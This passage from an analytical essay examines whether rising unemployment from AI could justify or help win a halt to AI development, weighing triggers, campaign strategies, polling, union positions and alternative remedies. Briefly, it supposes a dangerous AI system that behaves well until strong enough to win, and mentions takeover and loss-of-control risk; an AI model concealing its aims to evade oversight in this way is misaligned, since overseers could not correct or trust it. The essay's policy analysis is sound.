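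The unemployment rate is the only indicator in the table that is available quickly, hard for companies to influence and familiar enough for the public to accept. It could support a trigger based on a high rate or a large rise, as long as the rule doesn't attribute the unemployment to a particular cause. U-6, which includes people who work part-time but want full-time work, would be a useful check in case employers cut hours before they cut jobs.

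A rule could account for AI's role by requiring both a rise of one percentage point in the three-month average unemployment rate and evidence, in both ADP's records and government data, that employment in AI-exposed occupations is falling behind. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks the payroll data, and its researchers plan to update the main results every month. Independent statisticians would apply a method fixed in the law. If unemployment rose at the speed needed to reach 10% by May 2030, the three-month average would be one point higher after about eight months, and the figures would come out in the ninth, when nearly two million more people would be out of work.

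Such a rule would be less likely to trigger a pause in a recession unrelated to AI. It could still do so by mistake, because the gap between occupations has been widening since before any rise in unemployment. If a banking crisis began tomorrow, the second condition might well be met already, and the first would be met within months.

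## The argument for using job loss to win a ban

People can organise against job losses that nobody has measured precisely. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025), a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, proposes using anger about such losses to win a long-lasting international ban on research into more advanced AI. Sterri and Skjelbred want the ban because they think AI could wipe out humanity. Workers who set out to save their jobs would "incidentally" protect everyone from extinction.

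The plan has no numerical threshold. Campaigners would act once automation, or a well-founded expectation of it, had become "extensive enough". The argument has six steps:

1. Advanced AI could destroy humanity, and technical safety work may not prevent this, so survival may require a lasting ban.
2. Governments will not impose and enforce a ban until many people feel harmed or threatened by AI.
3. AI will cause mass unemployment, or a reasonable fear of it, before it can destroy humanity.
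4. The affected workers will organise against AI.
5. They will demand an end to frontier research and will not settle for compensation.
6. Movements in many countries will do this together, so that governments agree on a global ban and keep to it.

Sterri and Skjelbred use "ban" broadly, to include a moratorium that gives researchers time to make AI safe. They would much prefer a moratorium to a permanent ban if the research succeeded.

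### Accidents as warning shots

The idea that people must see harm before they will support a ban comes from *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The paper describes several ways humanity might survive AI, one of which is a ban on research that makes it more powerful. Such a ban faces three obstacles. People disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, governments and companies want its benefits, and each gains by continuing while the others stop. An accident could convince people of the danger and give rival governments an obvious point at which to agree.

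Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so the public sees no disaster and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. By preventing the first accident, the safety technology may also have prevented a ban. They suggest that some safety work should go into "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or a near miss to win a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

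The accident would have to be big enough to frighten people, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to dismiss as something engineers could fix. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accidents that held back reactor building. But they admit that car crashes kill more than a million people a year without leading to a ban on cars.

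Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say in a published reply that they proposed only to respond to accidents, not to cause or allow them. This is partly fair, but in their original paper they suggested that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards over licensing models beforehand, and noted that the first approach prevents fewer accidents. Choosing weaker prevention to help win a ban would come close to what Sterri and Skjelbred object to.

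Companies can also describe a small accident as a technical glitch, and a huge one may come too late. A dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, giving no warning at all. Even a deadly accident could be hard to recognise. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a forum post, imagines a medical AI that kills thousands of intensive-care patients in different ways, so each hospital at first finds its own explanation.

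Hugging Face was hacked in July 2026, after both papers came out, and the incident partly supports each side. It was a serious accident that occurred while people could still control AI, which Sterri and Skjelbred had thought might never happen. But as they predicted, the developer treated it largely as a fault to repair, and no ban followed. It did lead to pauses of several weeks and helped persuade Amodei to ask for a slowdown. Job loss has not yet had that much effect on any AI company.

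### Whether job loss comes first

Sterri and Skjelbred's argument depends on job losses being fast. When employers replace many people at once, the unemployed take time to find work and longer to retrain, and some may not try because they expect AI to take the next job too. If the losses are gradual, new kinds of work appear, governments calm people with small concessions, and laid-off workers blame themselves for not keeping up their skills.

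Dangerous systems could arrive before widespread job loss, because a company can build a powerful model much faster than thousands of employers can reorganise around it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that frontier models are so expensive that investors will stop paying unless they expect a profit. AI companies therefore have to sell products while they develop more powerful models, and those products should automate a lot of work before any model threatens humanity.

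The evidence since then is mostly against them. Companies have found the money for enormous data centres even though employers have so far blamed AI for relatively few layoffs, so investors evidently don't need to see mass layoffs first. AI companies can earn money from tools that help people work faster, and investors may accept years of losses in the hope of later profits. OpenAI designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity while US unemployment was still close to 4%. Astra has not threatened human survival, so mass unemployment could still come before a system that does. But a company can also use its best model to build the next one, even if no other employer has adopted that model.

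### Whether workers organise, and for what

The paper's historical example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. They show that displaced workers can become angry and radical, but they did not win a ban. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in any field, and think it usually only delays automation. The nearest case they offer is New Jersey, where an old law still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. They attribute the law to worries about automation, but its stated purpose is fire safety, and it protects one kind of job in one state. Sterri and Skjelbred could fairly answer that the Luddites could not vote, whereas most workers who lose their jobs to AI can.

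In their paper, Sterri and Skjelbred expect some workers to give up on retraining, and compare this to learned helplessness, a state of inaction that psychologists associate with depression. People in that state seem unlikely to start a mass movement, which is another reason to doubt the plan. Workers who still have jobs and fear losing them may be easier to organise, and the plan allows for this because it counts expected as well as actual job loss.

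American unions are not in a strong position to lead them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), about 11% of construction workers belonged to unions in 2025, but only 5.9% of other private-sector workers did, a group that includes many of the office workers AI might replace.

In April 2026, several union leaders joined Sanders at the Capitol to warn about AI. He and Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, compared the threat to jobs with NAFTA, the 1994 free-trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, according to the Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*. The comparison is not encouraging for anyone who wants a ban, because NAFTA lasted until 2020 even though unions opposed it from the start, and its replacement kept most of the free trade.

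Not all the leaders at the event wanted AI development to stop. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous". Fain wanted workers to get their "fair share" and has pressed for a 32-hour week, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Only the leaders of the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly backed a slowdown, Bloomberg Law found. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants said "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place", according to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). Regulation would end that pause, but Sterri and Skjelbred want something that lasts much longer. AFT president Randi Weingarten stood beside Sanders and later said her union did not support his data centre moratorium.

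At its June convention, the AFL-CIO demanded union labour on data centres and protections for workers, but did not call for a halt. Construction unions have a good reason to resist one. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that private construction apart from housing and data centres had shrunk by nearly 8% in a year, while data centre spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July. The electricians' union asked its members, who number about 900,000, to lobby Congress against any ban on building. But the president of a union of office workers has argued that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible.

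Each union's position seems to depend on how AI affects its own members' jobs. This may partly support Sterri and Skjelbred's argument, since they expect little mobilisation before the job losses arrive. More unions may turn against AI if their members start losing work, but construction workers would still want to build data centres.

Workers might also prefer compensation to a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred see this danger and suggest that it may make sense in the short run to oppose labour protections, taxes on the use of AI, and income payments such as a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. On this reasoning, they would have reason to oppose both Casar's tax and Wyden's higher unemployment benefits. That would also put them at odds with their intended allies. The AFL-CIO's technology institute is a partner in a series of policy papers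 that recommends stronger unemployment insurance as well as more bargaining power. The series includes the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*.

A government could also restrict the use of AI without restricting research. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want a human safety driver in every robotaxi. That would save drivers' jobs without limiting what AI companies could train. Sterri and Skjelbred think a ban on deployment alone would be dangerous, because laboratories would keep improving their models, and employers would adopt much stronger ones all at once when the ban collapsed. They may be right, but a driver would still gain more from the Teamsters' rule than from a ban on research, which would leave existing robotaxis on the road.

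### Support for rules and support for a halt

Public worry about jobs is widespread. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country, up from 64% in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. But Pew asked about the next 20 years, so people who expect a slow decline would have given the same answer as people who expect a sudden collapse. The question also did not cover what the government should do.

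In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, almost 75% of Americans wanted government action to prevent job loss from AI, and 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). That action could be a ban or something else, such as retraining. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans.

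Support for a halt depends heavily on how the question is worded. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, according to polls compiled by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The safety condition probably raised support, since few people want unsafe AI. Only 17% in the same survey said that nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, while another 40% wanted a halt until it was provably safe and controllable. Voters offered a choice between no regulation, required safeguards and a ban preferred safeguards, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

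Many Americans would therefore probably accept a pause, which is more support than most campaigns start with. But a ban is not their first choice, and these results do not show that fear for their jobs would make them prefer one.

### Several countries at once

Sterri and Skjelbred expect labour movements to coordinate across borders better than AI safety organisations, which have few members. Workers in countries with little automation could join in because they would expect it to reach them too.

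Cappelen and colleagues doubt this. If unrest in Europe led to a European ban, the United States and China could keep developing AI, and their faster economic growth would tempt others to abandon the ban. They argue that social unrest does not cross borders and that American workers have little influence on Chinese policy. The first claim is too strong, since uprisings spread from country to country in 1848 and again in 2011. American workers also wouldn't need to influence China if Chinese workers put pressure on their own government, though that is difficult because China allows only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls.

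Australia offers one example of what unions outside the United States might ask for. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, Donnelly (2026), secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, takes the warnings about losing control of AI seriously. She asks for a licensing system that could ultimately exclude unsafe models from the Australian market, though this would not stop a company from training them in California. She also wants Australia to act first and work with other democracies. Her demands have much in common with those of the American unions, and both want regulation rather than a ban.

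The plan fails if any step fails. If each of the last four steps had a 70% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could still find those odds worth taking if the attempt itself does little harm.

### Hastening unemployment

The plan might do great harm, because it depends on "accelerating, or, at a minimum, allowing" large-scale automation. Sterri and Skjelbred think speeding up automation may be the right policy for a considerable time, since businesses have been slow to adopt AI. They admit this could increase the risk of catastrophe. Skilled people who lose their jobs might use AI to commit atrocities, economic collapse could bring authoritarian governments to power, and international tension could lead to nuclear war. Campaigners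 would need enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos, and it is hard to see how they could control the amount.

Cappelen and colleagues add that the more an economy relies on AI, the harder it becomes to give up. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves argue that AI companies need sales to finance larger models. If so, persuading employers to adopt AI faster would help fund the research that Sterri and Skjelbred want to ban, and could lead to dangerous systems sooner. This seems a decisive reason against hastening automation, though not against preparing to organise workers if automation happens anyway.

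The campaigners defend their strategy by arguing that society normally allows automation even when it harms people, because almost everyone benefits in the long run. A company, for example, may replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice. The campaigners still call their strategy "ethically dubious", but consider it less bad than exploiting accidents. The comparison with an ordinary employer is weak. An employer who automates a job loses nothing if the dismissed worker finds a better one the next day, but the campaigners need her to stay angry. They also intend to stop AI's progress, which would reduce the long-run benefits that are supposed to justify the harm.

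Campaigning about jobs while worrying mainly about extinction is not dishonest in itself. People often support the same law for different reasons, and they can say so. The Berkeley researchers say openly that they hope mass unemployment will win support for their treaty, and Donnelly discusses workers' rights and the loss of human control in the same article. Campaigning this way becomes dishonest when campaigners who are helping to put workers out of work hide that from them.

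Sterri and Skjelbred come close to recommending this. They recognise that people who did nothing to prevent automation would have trouble leading a revolt against it, so they suggest that some members of the AI safety community speed up automation while others build alliances with the workers it angers. The plan would fail if the public found out about it, and they say that whether the community could keep it secret "remains an open question". This leaves aside whether keeping it secret would be right. Since they have published the idea, a union approached by an AI safety group has good reason to ask about it.

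An honest alliance would still have to agree on when the ban should end. Workers who joined to protect their jobs might be content to lift it once unemployment fell or the government offered them a good enough income. People who fear extinction would want it to last until researchers could make advanced AI safe, which Sterri and Skjelbred think might take decades. They also worry that a labour movement might ban alignment research along with other AI research, although they hope it would learn to tell the two apart. Both problems would be smaller if the campaigners had explained the danger of extinction to workers from the beginning.

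## Whether job loss is a sound reason to halt AI development

Some people would want to halt AI development to protect jobs even if they were certain that AI would never endanger anyone's life. Job loss justifies a halt on its own only if the loss would be bad, the halt would prevent a good part of it, and less drastic remedies could not do the same.

### Why job loss might justify a halt

AI could eliminate jobs faster than people can find or train for other work. Suppose AI could replace the workers in six million jobs, and employers cut a tenth of the remaining ones every quarter. They would cut 600,000 jobs in the first quarter, 540,000 in the second, and fewer each quarter after that. If retraining and new vacancies can place 300,000 people a quarter, about a million people would be waiting for work at the end of the second year. If employers instead cut a twentieth of the remaining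 jobs each quarter, they would cut 300,000 in the first quarter and fewer after that, so everyone could be placed as jobs disappeared. All six million jobs would still go eventually, but far fewer people would spend years out of work.

Many workers could probably cope with a change of job. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 70% of highly exposed US workers (26.5 million of 37.1 million) have jobs in which people are, on average, well able to move to other work. The other 10.6 million would find it harder, and even well-placed workers would struggle if millions of others applied for the same vacancies.

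The losses might also be permanent. A weaver who lost her job to a power loom could become a clerk, because the loom couldn't do clerical work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that AI may be a more general substitute for human thinking than any earlier technology. If AI can do clerical work too, and learns the next job faster than a displaced clerk can, retraining won't help the clerk. But a temporary halt would only postpone permanent losses, so it would be useful mainly if the government used the time to prepare for them.

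Workers could lose bargaining power even if they kept their jobs. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) warns that cheaper machine substitutes could substantially erode the value of human expertise. An employer has little reason to fear a strike if AI can take over the work immediately. This is an argument for acting early, because if a government promises to compensate workers later, they may by then lack the power to hold it to the promise. But they could still vote, and democracies pay pensions to retired people, who can't strike either.

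Work also gives people a purpose. Amodei considers the need for meaning and agency "ultimately more important" than income. He is optimistic that people can find them without being the best at anything, since they still devote their lives to chess and mountaineering although machines can do both better. That may not console someone laid off at 50 from a job she was proud of. But it is hard to see when a halt meant to protect people's sense of purpose could end, because nobody knows how to test whether a society is ready to live with much less work. A halt meant to protect incomes can end once the government has passed adequate income support.

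### What earlier technology did to jobs

People have feared mass joblessness from machines since at least the Luddites, and they have mostly been wrong. Democracy Journal points out that about 250 years after the Industrial Revolution began, industrial countries typically have plenty of jobs, and that the United States recently had about as many vacancies as unemployed people. It adds that automation can still hurt millions through lost work or lower pay. Even if the economy recovers over several decades, the people who lost their jobs may never do so.

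The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that favours stronger unions, argues that technology need not cause lasting unemployment. Its *Federal AI legislation*, which draws on a 2024 study by Bivens and Zipperer, attributes unemployment to a gap between what the economy could produce and what households, businesses and government spend. If AI lets every worker produce 10% more and total spending stays the same, employers need only about 91% (1 ÷ 1.1) of their workers. If spending also rises by 10%, they need all of them. A government can raise spending by cutting taxes or sending people money, and a central bank can do it by lowering interest rates. EPI also argues that both can act much faster than technology can raise output.

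Bivens and Zipperer also found that average unemployment was lower in business cycles with fast productivity growth. But strong demand can itself make businesses more productive, so the finding doesn't show that technology is harmless. EPI's argument also assumes that people will do the work that extra spending creates. If AI can do that work too, much of the money will be spent on computing. The argument is therefore strong for AI that helps people produce more, but weak for AI that does whole jobs without them.

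A similar argument relies on the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei turned to this more hopeful idea in May 2026, after a year of warning about white-collar jobs. If AI lets each programmer write twice as much software, and lower prices lead customers to buy three times as much, employers will need 50% more programmers. If customers buy only 50% more, a quarter of the programmers will lose their jobs.

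Customers need time to find uses for all that software, and Fortune (2026) notes that the paradox no longer holds if AI moves too fast for markets and workers to adjust. It also fails if AI can write the software alone, because customers could then buy any amount without anyone hiring a programmer.

Economists also appeal to comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, computing power would be limited, so it would make sense to use AI where its lead was greatest and leave the rest to people. This could keep people in work, but not necessarily at a decent wage, since nobody will pay a translator $30 for an hour's work that AI can do for 50 cents. Amodei thinks the pace of AI may overwhelm both mechanisms, although he presents lasting job loss as a serious possibility rather than a certainty.

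History gives good reason not to expect lasting mass unemployment from AI that still needs people to direct it, but it is a much weaker guide to AI that could do nearly all mental work, because no earlier machine could do that. Job losses from AI so far are too small and too disputed to show which kind of AI employers will end up with.

### What a halt would give up

In January 2026, Amodei said the economy might grow by 5% or 10% a year while unemployment reached 10%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. Unemployment that high would put about 10 million more people out of work than now, and paying each of them $50,000 a year would cost roughly $510 billion. If the US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, growth of 5% instead of 2% would add $900 billion to output in the first year and nearly $1.9 trillion in the second. The country could replace the lost wages and still be richer,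 but a halt would give up that extra growth.

The government might not collect the money. In the first year it would have to take more than half of the extra output. Amodei suggests paying for long-term income support with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, but Congress could refuse both. That risk is a stronger reason to pass the support before the job losses arrive than to stop the growth. Sanders's moratorium is meant to make Congress pass it early.

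A halt would also delay medical research. Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. If researchers discover a drug a year later, patients will usually get it a year later too, even though US and European regulators typically take seven or eight years to process a candidate. The halt would delay only discoveries that need better models, since researchers could keep using the current ones.

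A government can replace most of a laid-off worker's pay, but it cannot compensate someone who dies because a halt delayed a drug. This is a strong reason against a long halt to save jobs that people value mainly for the wages. It is a weaker reason against a halt to protect people from losses that money can't make up for, such as the loss of a life's work, though even then it is hard to rank that loss above a death.

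### Whether a halt would save the jobs

Return to the six million jobs that existing models could replace, with employers cutting a tenth of the remainder each quarter. Suppose the government stops the training of new models after eight quarters. The number of replaceable jobs that still exist is then

6 million × 0.9⁸ ≈ 2.6 million

and about 3.4 million have gone. The other 2.6 million are still to go, because employers can keep deploying the models they have. If nobody who lost a job found another, unemployment would have risen from 4% to 6% when the halt began, and would go on rising towards 7.5%. Voters who had supported the halt to save jobs might well decide that it had failed.

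Changing the speed of adoption does not rescue the idea:

| Share of remaining jobs cut each quarter | Gone when training stops | Still to go | Lost in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 million | 4.0 million | 0.7 million |
| 10% | 3.4 million | 2.6 million | 0.9 million |
| 20% | 5.0 million | 1.0 million | 0.6 million |

Stopping training saves none of the six million jobs, however quickly employers adopt AI. Most of the losses come after the halt if adoption is slow, and before it starts if adoption is fast.

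It would, however, prevent losses to better models. Suppose that from the ninth quarter onwards, continued training would have made another 500,000 jobs replaceable every quarter, and employers would have cut those at the same rate of 10%. The government could stop training, or it could let training continue and limit deployment so that employers cut only 5% of the replaceable jobs each quarter. It could also do both. The table counts jobs lost from the ninth quarter on, in millions:

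| Time since the government acted | No action | Training halt | Deployment limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.34 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 2 years | 2.91 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 0.87 |
| 5 years | 8.32 | 2.27 | 5.56 | 1.66 |

In the first year, the training halt prevents about a third of the job losses and the deployment limit nearly half. After two years the halt prevents slightly more than the limit, and after five it prevents 73% of the losses, compared with 33% for the limit. A training halt is therefore a poor emergency measure but could protect many jobs if it lasted for years. A halt meant to protect jobs should start well before unemployment rises, but an unemployment trigger would start it afterwards.

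These results depend on the invented figure of 500,000 more jobs becoming replaceable each quarter. If better models made only 100,000 more jobs replaceable each quarter, the halt would prevent about 16% of the losses over two years instead of 49%. AI companies might also respond to a halt by moving their researchers to selling and adapting current models. If that raised the rate of cuts from 10% to 15% a quarter, 1.2 million jobs would be lost in the first year, nearly as many as with no halt. The example also leaves out any new jobs that AI creates. The losses held off by the halt would begin once training resumed.

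### Remedies that leave training alone

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the possible responses to AI's effects on work into four kinds:

| Kind | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the replacement of workers | An Illinois law against using AI in place of mental health professionals |
| Steers | Guide workers and employers towards less vulnerable kinds of work | Training more nurses; government purchasing that favours AI built to help workers |
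| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | Unemployment benefits, wage insurance, retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or who owns the new wealth | A shorter working week, public shares in AI companies |

None of the four requires a halt to AI development. Brookings stresses that even the brakes slow only automation and need not discourage employers from adopting AI in other ways. For example, a clinic in Illinois can still use AI to write up notes as long as a human treats the patient.

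Brakes are the closest of these options to a halt. Illinois also banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers in 2025, and bills in other states would protect teachers, media workers and truck drivers. Legislators have to write such rules one occupation at a time, and safety often gives them a second reason to act, which they would lack for accountants or copywriters. Brakes also do little about companies that never had workers to replace. Amodei notes that teams of a few people are already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. If one of them takes the customers of a firm with 500 employees, those 500 people can lose their jobs even though no employer replaced a worker with AI.

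Steering policies try to change what employers use AI for. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. A tool that helps a nurse do work that once needed a specialist would qualify. But an employer can often use the same model to assist a worker one year and replace her the next. Taxes affect that choice, and the three economists want employers to face more equal taxes on labour and capital.

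Retention incentives, which Amodei supports, would give employers a tax break for avoiding layoffs. They are expensive because most of the money goes to employers who would have kept their staff anyway. If the government paid $5,000 a year for each worker kept in ten million exposed jobs, and employers would otherwise have cut a tenth of those jobs, a scheme that worked perfectly would save a million jobs for $50 billion a year, or $50,000 per job. It would probably save fewer and cost more per job, because an employer who can save $50,000 a year by replacing a worker with AI will not keep her for $5,000.

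Wage insurance seems better value. As Amodei describes it, the government would pay people the difference if they had to take a lower-paid job. Someone who went from $70,000 to $50,000 would receive $20,000 a year, so helping a million such people would cost $20 billion a year. The payment encourages people to take a new job soon, before their skills go out of date. But it helps only those who find a job, and if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, many people wouldn't find one. Amodei would then want long-term income support for a significant part of the labour force, perhaps through a universal basic income.

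In an interview reported by Good Morning America (2026), he described wage insurance, retention incentives and better unemployment insurance as ways to get people through "a bumpy but relatively usual transition". A government can start with these and add income support if the losses prove permanent. Starting with a halt makes less sense, because the government would accept all its drawbacks before knowing whether the transition was unusual.

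Income support cannot give people bargaining power at work. EPI argues that the balance of power between employers and workers largely determines whether workers share the gains from technology, and it wants to make joining a union easier. Unions have had some success with older workplace technology. The Communications Workers of America, for instance, won contracts with AT&T and Verizon that limit how often managers monitor calls. But Brookings researchers found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to a union. A union also has less leverage if the employer no longer needs its members, so this remedy has to come early.

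### Amodei on slowing deployment

In his June essay, Amodei asks for policies that slow job loss and says governments should readily accept some inefficiency to get them. He would also let the government block a model's release, but only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could not use this power against a model that was safe but likely to put a million people out of work.

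In early December he went further and said that AI deployment may need to slow because of the risk to jobs, according to 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a Chinese newsflash. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) also describes his concern as being about the pace of deployment. The remark carries some weight because Anthropic makes its money from deployment. But neither report mentions a threshold or who would slow deployment, so the remark still falls well short of a trigger.

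He was right to focus on deployment. In the invented example, limiting it was the faster way to save jobs, and it would also reduce the number of people waiting for new ones. Researchers could keep developing models for medicine while employers in other fields adopted AI more slowly. But a deployment limit does nothing about dangerous capabilities, so someone who fears both unemployment and an AI takeover would need a second rule.

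### Comparing ways to slow AI

The blogger felipecalerof reaches a similar conclusion in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* by matching each tool to a type of harm. A fixed cap suits a harm that appears suddenly once AI passes some level of capability, such as the ability to cause a catastrophe. A tax suits a harm that grows gradually, as job loss does when employers adopt more AI, because it allows the most valuable uses to continue and discourages the rest.

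| Tool | Main effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax on tokens | Makes all use of AI dearer | Also discourages uses that help workers |
| Data centre moratorium | Limits training and deployment together | Also affects narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| Six-month training pause | Delays the next large models | Progress can speed up afterwards |
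| Cap and tax on research computing | Slows the arrival of better models | Affects job loss only indirectly |
| Deployment tax that rises with capability | Slows the use of the most capable models | Regulators would struggle to rank models, and employers can switch to free ones |

Better chips and algorithms would build up during a short training pause and speed up progress afterwards. For this reason, felipecalerof would rather slow AI during a "critical window", when preparation does the most good. For unemployment, that could be when the first workers are losing their jobs, because politicians are most willing to act then. This is a good argument for some kind of economic trigger, but not for one that stops training.

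The post also explains why pausing large training runs might slow research less than people expect. By one estimate, the final training run uses only about a tenth of the computation that a company spends on research and development, so a pause on final runs alone could leave the company with up to nine-tenths of its research computing. For catastrophic risks, the post therefore recommends a cap on all research computing, with a tax just below the cap. For job loss, it recommends the deployment tax that rises with capability.

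That tax would itself be conditional, since there would be no tax if AI replaced few workers. If employers mostly replaced workers with the most capable models, the rate would rise with capability. If replacement depended on how much AI employers used and not on which model, the rate would be the same for every model. But somebody would again have to work out which jobs AI had replaced, and also which model had replaced each one.

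Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how high the tax can go. Suppose a leading model could do a job for $10,000 a year, and an employer could run an open model that does it equally well for $12,000. A tax of more than 20% would lead the employer to use the open model, and the worker would still lose her job. felipecalerof acknowledges this and calls the proposal tentative. The tax would work only while leading models could replace workers whom open models could not.

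According to the post, a full pause could still be right in a few situations, including when the harm arrives suddenly or when preparing for it would take a very long time. Job loss seldom hits a whole economy suddenly, but reorganising a society around much less paid work could take decades. People who expect AI to make that necessary therefore have a better case for a long halt than people who expect a few difficult years.

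### A limit on general ability

All these remedies would be easier to time if a trigger could act before anyone lost a job. Inverted Passion's *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI* suggests one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Under this proposal, governments would give every new AI the kind of tests psychologists use to measure adults' mental abilities, and ban the deployment of any that scored above a set level of generality. Companies could still sell narrow AI, such as AlphaFold, and researchers could still study general AI.

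The proposal would stop deployment based on the test score, but it gives no figure for the threshold. It also sets no condition for lifting the ban on a model, except that governments would probably review the measure every quarter. Its main advantage over an unemployment trigger is that nobody has to show what caused a layoff, and a recession can't set it off.

But generality is a poor guide to which jobs a model will replace. The rule would allow a self-driving system, which can do almost nothing except drive, even though it could put millions of drivers out of work. The same rule could ban a general assistant that mostly helps lawyers work faster.

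An average score could also mislead. Suppose the test measures ten abilities, each scored out of 100, and the ban starts at an average of 80. A model that scores 95 on eight abilities and 10 on the other two averages 78, so the government allows it, although it could take over any job that needs only those eight abilities. Another model scores 81 on everything and is banned, although it may be too unreliable to replace anyone. An average is informative about people because someone who scores high on most mental tests is usually reasonably good at the rest, but AI models can have much more uneven abilities.

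Companies could also get around the test by selling ten narrow models together, with a simple program to pass each task to the right one. The government would have to test the whole product, and retest it whenever a company added a part. It would have to decide whether "deployment" includes a company's use of a general model in its own offices. If internal use didn't count, an AI company could replace its own staff, or use the model to compete with firms in other industries, without selling it.

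A better indicator would be the share of tasks in real occupations that an AI product can complete as well as a worker and at lower cost. It would still measure the product before employers bought it, so the trigger could take effect early, and it would count the driving system. It could not predict how many employers would replace their staff, because a product that can do 90% of a job may replace the worker or let her concentrate on the other 10%.

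Inverted Passion responds to people who want general AI for hard problems by arguing that humans can "fill the generality gap". They can, but more slowly, and patients waiting for a treatment would be among those harmed by the delay. The proposed ban is at least better targeted than a training halt, because it restricts what companies sell to employers, whereas a halt would hold back research in order to limit what employers do.

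### Who pays if one country halts alone

If the United States tried to protect jobs by halting the training of new AI models, and no other country did the same, AI companies, their shareholders and the construction workers who build data centres would lose first. If foreign companies later developed better AI and used it to offer cheaper software, translation or customer service, American firms in those businesses would lose customers and lay off some of the workers the halt was meant to protect. Nurses, bus drivers and primary school teachers would be less at risk because their work is hard to import.

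The halt would also make compensation harder to pay for. Amodei's plan relies partly on taxing AI companies, and governments can tax domestic companies more easily than foreign ones. A country that halted alone could still have some of the unemployment but collect little of the tax revenue. Countries without large AI companies are already in nearly the same position, which may be why he wants governments to coordinate their economic support.

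Amodei would accept only a global pause and doubts that one would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He prefers national regulation, chip export controls, faster adoption of safeguards, and limits on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. If these measures gained the extra year or two he hopes for, workers would gain time too, but only those whose jobs today's models cannot yet do.

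A limit on deployment is easier for one country to adopt alone. American companies could keep developing models and selling them abroad, so the United States would lose less of its lead over China. It would still lose some, because slower sales at home would leave AI companies with less money for research. Employers who compete with foreign firms would also be at a disadvantage. A government could reduce that problem by starting with work that has to be done locally, as Illinois did with therapy and teaching. That would leave programmers and translators largely unprotected. Wage insurance and income support would probably help them more than any halt their own country could impose.
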